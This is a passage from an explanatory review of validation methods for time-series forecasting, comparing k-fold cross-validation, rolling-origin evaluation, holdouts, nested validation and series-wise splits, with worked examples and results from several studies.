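The one-weight argument treats the sum of squares in the denominator as a constant. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that the test value $y_t$ affects the denominator because it is an input to later training windows, so the third term is generally not zero in a finite series. Lusompa proves this for the one-lag model, even when the candidate model is exactly right, and notes that the bias disappears as the series grows.

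Lusompa doesn't say how large the bias is, but warns that it can differ between candidate models and so change which one cross-validation picks. Lusompa suggests that forecasters worried about the bias use versions of cross-validation that also leave out the test point's neighbours, which may do better on short series.

### Where the argument fails

If a model underfits, meaning it misses part of the pattern, its errors are correlated and the third term is no longer close to zero. For example, suppose a series has 100 values, each 0.9 times the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1, and a model always forecasts the average of its training data. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which is k-fold with one window per fold, estimates the model's error at 4.45. Its real expected error is 5.22 for the next value after the series ends and 6.17 for values far ahead. The estimate is too low because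 each test value resembles its neighbours, which are included in the average. For the one-lag model, the estimate is within about 1% of the real error of 1.01.

K-fold therefore understates the error of a model that underfits. Here the right model still scores much better, but if the models were closer, k-fold could favor the wrong one. For this reason, Caceres and Hyndman include a Ljung-Box test in *CVar*, their R function that runs k-fold on neural autoregressions, and tell users not to rely on the cross-validated errors if the model underfits. A forecaster whose model fails the test should usually add lags or flexibility before worrying about the folds.

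**Recurrent state.** A network that carries its state along the whole series can't easily skip the windows that random folds remove. Hewamalage and colleagues say that rolling-origin evaluation is the only feasible choice for such models and for traditional methods that also work through a series in order. But an LSTM that starts every window from a blank state and receives a fixed number of past values is effectively an autoregression, so the argument for random folds can apply to it.

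The argument covers models whose only inputs are past values of the series. A model can use other inputs to locate a test window in time. Suppose a flexible network forecasts a random walk with a noise variance of 1, with the date as an input. If the days before and after a test day are both in the training set, the network can forecast the midpoint of their values, with an expected squared error of 0.5. A forecast based only on the past has an expected squared error of at least 1.

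Neighbouring hours share the same weather, so random folds put near-copies of the test hours into the training set, according to *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026). The paper recommends keeping whole days or weeks together, rolling the forecast origin, or holding out a final period, ideally a full year.

Cross-validation can also choose the wrong model when series are short, even if the outside inputs carry no information about time. In *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 series that depended on two lags and some outside inputs. They used 10-fold cross-validation to choose between two models that had only one lag and differed by one outside input. Scoring the test points one at a time picked the worse model more often as the dependence between successive values grew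 stronger. This dependence hardly affected the results when they scored each test block as a whole, using the probability the model gave to all the block's values together. They stress that a method that is valid in large samples can still choose the wrong model in small ones.

Random folds surround every test window with training windows from the same period, so the estimate includes the error from fitting the model but not the error added when the series later changes. In the earlier example, where $\phi$ changed from 0.5 to 0.9 after training, k-fold on the training period would give an error near 1.00 for a model whose error in the test period is 1.84.

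Rolling-origin evaluation detects a change that has already begun in the data. Hewamalage and colleagues point out, however, that no method can anticipate a sudden break after the series ends, and that even rolling-origin evaluation would then badly underestimate the error. They also describe a way to keep using k-fold. If the trend and seasonality are regular, the forecaster can remove them, or forecast the changes between values instead of the values, and then apply k-fold to the resulting series if it is stationary.

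### Training on the future

The most common objection to random folds is that they let the model train on data from after the test window. In the first fold of the table, the model that predicts point 5 has trained on point 12. The documentation of Stan, a language for statistical modelling, supports this objection. It describes leave-one-out as suitable if the data have no dependence over time, or if the forecaster only wants to assess the part of the model that doesn't involve time. Otherwise it favours leaving out future data, which requires refitting the model as the forecast origin moves.

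Bergmeir and colleagues reply that k-fold turns forecasting into filling in missing values. As Hewamalage and colleagues explain it, a well-fitted, purely autoregressive model forecasts from a set of lags and has no other information about where those lags fall in the series. For such a model, filling a gap in the middle of a stationary series is the same task as predicting the next value, so the error on the gap estimates the forecast error.

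The reply holds under its own assumptions, but the one-weight model shows that part of the objection remains. The noise in later training windows adds no bias, but those windows include the test value among their inputs, which is the only source of Lusompa's bias. Rolling-origin evaluation avoids it because every training window comes before the test window. Outside those assumptions the objection is much stronger, as the random walk with a date input shows.

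Hewamalage and colleagues recommend rolling-origin evaluation unless the series is short. For short series, they recommend k-fold cross-validation after checking for correlated errors and non-stationarity.

### Nested validation

Cross-validation can be used to choose a model or to estimate its accuracy, and the two uses have different requirements. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, a 2021 paper, treats model selection as a separate task. A method that overstated every candidate's error by 5% would still pick the right model but would misreport its accuracy. Even an unbiased method underestimates the chosen model's error on average, just as the lowest of many test errors tends to be too low.

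Nested validation keeps the two uses apart by running the whole search again inside each training set. On the twelve points, the first round looks like this:

| Step | Trains on | Evaluates on |
|---|---|---|
| Try every setting | 1–6 | 7 |
| Try every setting again | 1–7 | 8 |
| Retrain with the best setting | 1–8 | 9 |

The errors on points 7 and 8 are validation errors, and the error on point 9 is a test error because it played no part in the choice. The next round moves everything forward by one point, searching on points 8 and 9 and testing on point 10. Point 9 can help with the choice in the second round because that round doesn't test on it.

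The search may choose different settings in different rounds, so the average test error describes the forecaster's procedure, including the search, rather than one fixed setting. If the chosen setting varies a lot from round to round, the validation errors probably don't reliably distinguish the candidates, and a simple setting is as good a choice as any.

The drawback is computing time. With ten settings, each round above takes 20 training runs for the search and one for the final fit, so four rounds take 84. Testing all ten settings at the four origins would take only 40 runs, but the winner's error would underestimate its error on new data. As a compromise, *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* recommends searching with time-ordered folds inside the training period and then using the test period once. That takes 21 runs here, but the result again depends on a single test period.

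Each fold should use only its own training rows to estimate everything the forecaster learns from the data, including scaling, the filling of missing values and the choice of inputs. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes a free forecasting app with optional nested validation. In an earlier version, the validation rows had some influence on how the app prepared the data and which inputs it kept. Since version 6.1.1, the app has recomputed these steps inside every fold. For filling gaps and clipping outliers, the correction changed the cross-validation scores by 0.03 or less.

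After the nested rounds produce an error estimate, the forecaster repeats the search on all the data and trains the final network with the selected setting.

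## Which validation methods estimate forecast error best

A validation method estimates a model's error on unseen data. To check these estimates, researchers hold out the last part of a series, use several validation methods to estimate the model's error from the rest, retrain the model on everything before the held-out part, and measure its actual error there. The best method is the one whose estimates are usually closest to the actual error.

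The actual error depends partly on chance. If the hidden part has 60 points and the model's one-step errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the root-mean-square error over those points has a standard deviation of 0.09. Even an estimate equal to the model's exact expected error would miss the measured error by about 0.07 on average, and no validation method can reliably do better. Studies therefore need many series to tell which methods are better.

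### Stationary and changing series

In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) compared validation methods on 62 real series, including water use in Porto, air quality in an Italian city and daily share prices. Their main model, a rule-based method called Cubist, forecast one step ahead from past values alone. They used each validation method to estimate the model's error from the first 70% of each series, then compared the estimates with its error on the last 30%.

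The study compared 11 methods. Four were kinds of k-fold cross-validation, with random or blocked folds and with or without a gap around the test windows. Five were versions of rolling-origin evaluation. The other two were a single holdout, which splits the data once by date, and a repeated holdout. The repeated holdout picks ten random forecast origins, trains on the stretch before each one and tests on the stretch after it.

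Cerqueira and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated stationary series of 200 values. K-fold cross-validation generally beat the single holdout, as Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo had found, but the best method overall depended on how the series were generated. Rolling-origin evaluation with a gap ranked best when each value depended on the previous three. When each value depended on the previous random shock, k-fold methods ranked best and rolling-origin evaluation ranked worst.

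They then used a statistical test for stationarity to split the real series into 31 stationary and 31 changing ones. On the stationary series, k-fold with random folds had the best average rank. On the changing series, it was among the worst, and the two holdout methods did best. Over all the real series, k-fold tended to underestimate the error, while holdout and rolling-origin methods tended to overestimate it, probably because they trained on less data than the final model.

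An enlarged version of the study appeared in 2020 with 174 real series, 97 of them stationary. Repeated holdout was again the most accurate method for non-stationary series, but the earlier result for stationary series did not hold. Hewamalage and colleagues report that blocked folds worked best on stationary series, and according to *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, ordinary k-fold was the worst method over all 174 series. Because the ranking for stationary series reversed when the sample grew from 31 to 97, the early success of random folds on real data deserves little weight.

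A simple calculation shows why k-fold struggles when a series changes. Suppose the noise variance rises evenly from 1.0 at the start of the available data to 2.0 at the end, and keeps rising at the same rate through a hidden period that makes up the last 30% of the whole series. If the model adds no error of its own, the estimates are:

| Method | Where it tests | Estimated MSE |
|---|---|---|
| K-fold | evenly over all the available data | 1.50 |
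| Repeated holdout | random stretches in the last 40% | 1.80 on average |
| Single holdout | the last 30% | 1.85 |
| Actual error | the hidden period | 2.21 |

All three estimates are too low because forecasting gets harder after the validation data end. K-fold is furthest off because it gives the calm early years as much weight as the recent ones. The single holdout comes closest here because difficulty rises steadily. When difficulty varies erratically from month to month, a single test period is less reliable than an average over ten, which may be why repeated holdout did better on the real series.

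#### Were the models equipped for changing series?

Hewamalage and colleagues question how much the 2020 result proves, because nothing in its models dealt explicitly with the changes in the series. The models were Cubist, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Machine-learning models are usually poor at forecasting values outside the range they trained on, and if a model forecasts badly for that reason, tuning its settings with any validation method has limited value.

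A rising series shows how this could bias the comparison. Suppose a series rises by 1 at every step, with a little noise. A random forest forecasts by averaging training targets, so after training on the first 100 steps it cannot forecast much above 100, and its root-mean-square error over the next 30 steps is about 18. K-fold with random folds on the first 100 steps would estimate an error of only 1 or 2, because nearly every test value lies within the training range. If the forest were trained on the changes between steps instead, the rise would become a constant average change of 1, and the k-fold estimate would be close to the actual error.

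The objection is weaker for simple trends. In the 2019 version of the study, Cerqueira and colleagues differenced 33 of the 62 series, replacing the values with the changes between them, before they tested for stationarity. Many of the series they classed as non-stationary were therefore still changing in some other way, such as in how much they fluctuated. Estimating the error of a poorly prepared model is also a legitimate task, since companies use such models.

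Hewamalage and colleagues agree that methods that keep the time order are generally the most suitable for changing series. If the change is gradual, they consider a validation period at the end of the series most appropriate, because the change has probably already begun there. K-fold is still an option if the forecaster can first make the series stationary. However, they cite a comparison by Salles and colleagues in which no single transformation was best for every dataset, so the forecaster has to check that the chosen one has worked. Unless it clearly has, repeated holdout or rolling-origin evaluation is safer.

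#### Networks that forecast from the weather

The studies so far used models that forecast a series from its own past. *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction* (Doll, Liesch and colleagues, 2026) tested an LSTM network and a convolutional network that predict water levels from weather data such as rainfall and temperature, without using past water levels. The tests covered 100 wells in Brandenburg, Germany. Because networks like these do not need recent water levels, they can produce forecasts decades ahead from climate scenarios.

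Doll and colleagues compared blocked k-fold, repeated holdout and a single holdout. The estimates from blocked k-fold best represented the networks' actual performance, while those from the single holdout, the usual method in groundwater research, were the most uncertain. The researchers warn that exceptional years make a single holdout risky. If the only very dry period falls in the validation data, the network is tested on conditions it never trained on, and settings chosen on that data may suit only those conditions.

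This result favours blocked k-fold, although the mathematical argument for k-fold covers only models that use past values of the series. The reason may be that groundwater responds to dry and wet spells that come and go, so testing on every part of the record covers more kinds of weather than testing on its last few years. Blocked k-fold would not have this advantage on a series with a lasting trend.

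### Choosing between models on short and long series

Forecasters often care more about which model has the smallest error than about the size of that error. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* tested ten validation methods on this task, using 3,111 series with at least 500 values each. Most were daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. For each series, the study used every method to choose among 50 models, which included small neural networks, random forests and linear models. It then measured how much larger the chosen model's error was than the best model's in a held-out final period.

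The methods picked the best of the 50 models only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for random choice. Missing the best model usually added little error, however, because many of the 50 had similar errors. The table gives the median extra error, in percent, for six of the methods when each averaged its errors over the folds.

| Method | All series | Under 1,000 values | Over 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
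| Blocked k-fold | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| Blocked k-fold with a gap | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| K-fold with random folds | 0.32 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| Rolling origin, growing training set | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| Repeated holdout | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Single holdout | 0.58 | 2.25 | 0.51 |

The model chosen by blocked k-fold typically had an error 0.29% higher than that of the best available model, and the one chosen by a single holdout 0.58% higher. Apart from the single holdout, the differences between methods were far smaller than the spread between series. Every method also led to some choices with much higher error than the best available model.

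A validation method that estimates error poorly can still choose models well. Random folds gave the worst estimates of the size of the error in the 2020 study, but in the table they came within 0.04 percentage points of the best method at choosing a model. Repeated holdout, the most accurate estimator on changing series, had no advantage in choosing models.

For series under 1,000 values, the extra error was about four to six times as large as for longer ones, so the choice of method matters more. K-fold with a gap and k-fold with random folds had the lowest extra errors, which agrees with the advice of Hewamalage and colleagues to use k-fold on short series. The study also recommends dropping the first rounds of rolling-origin evaluation on short series, because their training sets are too small to be representative. The evidence for this is weak, since dropping the first 40% of the rounds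 lowered the extra error from 1.44% to 1.30% when the method averaged the models' ranks, but left it at 1.39% when the method averaged errors. Dropping rounds does save computing time.

For series over 1,000 values, blocked k-fold and rolling-origin evaluation were practically tied, so a forecaster can choose between them on other grounds. Rolling-origin evaluation is the better default when the series might be changing. A single holdout was the fastest method. It doubled the extra error even on long series, to about half a percent, but that may be acceptable if each training run takes hours.

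The candidates were mostly standard machine-learning models fitted to one series at a time. Large networks trained on many series allow another way to split the data.

### Splitting by series as well as by time

A retailer with sales records from ten shops can split them by time, training one global model on all ten shops up to June and testing it on all ten in July. The retailer could also split by both series and time, training on seven shops up to June and testing on the other three in July. This second split tests whether the model can forecast a shop's sales when it receives that shop's past sales as inputs but has never trained on them.

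Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, compared a split by time with six ways of splitting by series. They used ten neural network designs and 11 datasets, which contained 5,776 series in total on subjects such as tourism, electricity use and road traffic. In the main experiment they kept a random 30% of the series out of all training and tuning. They then used each validation method to choose a network, retrained it on the remaining 70% of the series and tested it on the final stretch of every series, including the unseen ones. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

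They measured error with a version of MASE based on a seasonal naive forecast. In the table, "average miss" is the average distance between the estimated and actual error, and "underestimates" is the share of estimates that were too low. With 11 datasets and three seeds, each method had 33 chances to pick the best network.

| Split | Average miss | Underestimates | Best network picked | Final error | Average rank |
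|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By time | 0.109 | 32% | 9 of 33 | 0.883 | 4.88 |
| By series, one random split | 0.141 | 37% | 12 of 33 | 0.858 | 3.55 |
| By series, five random splits | 0.132 | 26% | 7 of 33 | 0.859 | 3.97 |
| By series, five splits using part of the series | 0.140 | 27% | 10 of 33 | 0.857 | 3.71 |
| By series, five folds | 0.124 | 26% | 8 of 33 | 0.877 | 3.56 |
| By series, one bootstrap sample | 0.120 | 32% | 8 of 33 | 0.864 | 4.30 |
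| By series, five bootstrap samples | 0.126 | 26% | 5 of 33 | 0.863 | 4.03 |

Bootstrap validation trains the model on series drawn at random with replacement, so some series appear several times, and tests it on the series that were never drawn.

The split by time gave the most accurate error estimates but led to the worst average rank for the final forecasts. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that splitting by time is better for estimating the size of the error, while splitting by series leads to better forecasts when new series will appear. They also report that splits by series underestimate the error less often.

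No method had all of these advantages. The single random split by series had the best average rank but underestimated the error more often than any other method. Apart from the five-fold split, the methods that underestimated it least often, about 26% of the time, had middling ranks. A forecaster who wants cautious estimates and good final forecasts from a split by series might reasonably choose five folds, but the final error with five folds was barely lower than with the split by time.

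#### How large the differences are

The single split by series had an average final error of 0.858, against 0.883 for the split by time. Nearly all of that difference comes from two datasets:

| Datasets | Final error, split by time | Final error, one split by series | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1.115 | 0.920 | 0.195 |
| Quarterly tourism | 1.387 | 1.304 | 0.083 |
| Average of the other nine | 0.801 | 0.801 | under 0.001 |

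The Weather dataset alone accounts for 72% of the total difference. It has only 21 series of about a year of daily values each, so just seven were new at test time. Without it, the average errors are 0.859 and 0.852, a difference of less than 1%.

The ranks do not depend on the size of any one difference, but they are also uncertain. If all seven methods were equally good, each would have an expected rank of 4, and its average rank over 11 datasets would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The average rank of the split by time is 1.5 standard deviations worse than 4. Counting the three seeds as independent repetitions would reduce the standard deviation to 0.35 and make the result look more convincing, at 2.5 standard deviations.

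The results under the three seeds do not seem to be independent. For the split by time, two of the seeds give identical final errors to three decimal places on 10 of the 11 datasets, which would be very unlikely if changing the seed had changed everything random. Under the third seed, the main comparison of average errors reverses, with 0.862 for the split by time and 0.874 for the single split by series. The split by time still has the worst average rank there, so the ranking is more stable than the averages.

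Cerqueira and colleagues also ran the experiment with every series included in training. The split by time then gave error estimates that were off by the least on average, 0.092, and the best final forecasts, with an average error of 0.849 and an average rank of 3.45. The best of the splits by series had an average error of 0.859. This difference, too, is small enough to be due to chance, but it suggests that splitting by series has no benefit when the set of series is fixed, although most of the splits by series still underestimated the error less often, at about 24% to 26% against 31%.

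In this second experiment, the average miss for five bootstrap samples is 14.321, while every other method's is between 0.09 and 0.13. The average covers 330 estimates, so a single estimate that was wrong by about 4,700 would be enough to cause this. A network whose training failed in one fold could produce such an error, but Cerqueira and colleagues do not explain the figure. The same method's final forecasts look normal, so the failure affected the error estimates but apparently not the choice of network. Looking at the errors of separate folds before averaging them can help catch such failures.

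#### Why a new series is a different test

*Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (Butera, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why new series might need their own test. A global model has to use its input window both to identify the kind of series and to forecast it, and identifying the series can require a longer window than forecasting it.

Suppose half the series in a dataset multiply their last value by 0.5 at each step and the other half by 0.9, with noise of variance 1 added. If the multiplier were given, the model would need only the last value. Without it, a model that uses 0.7 for both kinds has an expected squared error about 0.05 higher on the first kind and 0.21 higher on the second. A longer window shows how slowly the series moves, so the model can choose the right multiplier. Butera and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a global model needs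 a window longer than the number of past values that actually matter to reach the lowest possible error. In their simulation of 1,000 series that each depended on two past values, networks trained on one series were almost as accurate as possible with a window of two, while a global network needed a much longer window.

Their argument suggests a possible problem with a split by time, though they did not study validation methods. A large network may learn to recognise particular training series and do well on their later values. This would not help it on a new series, and a split by time would not reveal the weakness. The results on Weather fit this explanation. The networks chosen with the split by time had an average error of 1.115 when some series were new and 0.941 when none were. For the networks chosen with one split by series, the errors were 0.920 and 0.936.

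A forecaster who expects new shops, sensors or products should test on series left out of training, using values from after the training period. The evidence that this leads to a better choice of network is suggestive at best, but a single split by series takes no more computation than an ordinary holdout, and it estimates the error on new series, which the forecaster needs to know. If the set of series will stay the same, splitting by time is enough.

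### The gap has not been entered in these comparisons

None of these studies includes the gap between training and test error, or training error alone, among the methods it compares. The study of 3,111 series could easily have included the rule "choose the model with the smallest gap" as an eleventh method, judged by the extra error of the models it chose. The rule would have favoured underfitted models, such as the one in the shop example that ignores Saturdays, but none of the studies measures how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by following it.

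Information criteria such as the AIC are an established way to correct training error for model complexity. Hewamalage and colleagues note that, for time series models, choosing the lowest AIC is equivalent in large samples to choosing the lowest squared error on new one-step forecasts. The AIC needs no validation data, so it suits short series and simple models. However, it cannot compare models from different families, or a model of the original values with a model of their changes, because the measures of fit are calculated differently or on different data. It also measures complexity by counting parameters, which works poorly for neural networks. For large datasets and machine-learning models, Hewamalage and colleagues generally prefer to hold out data.
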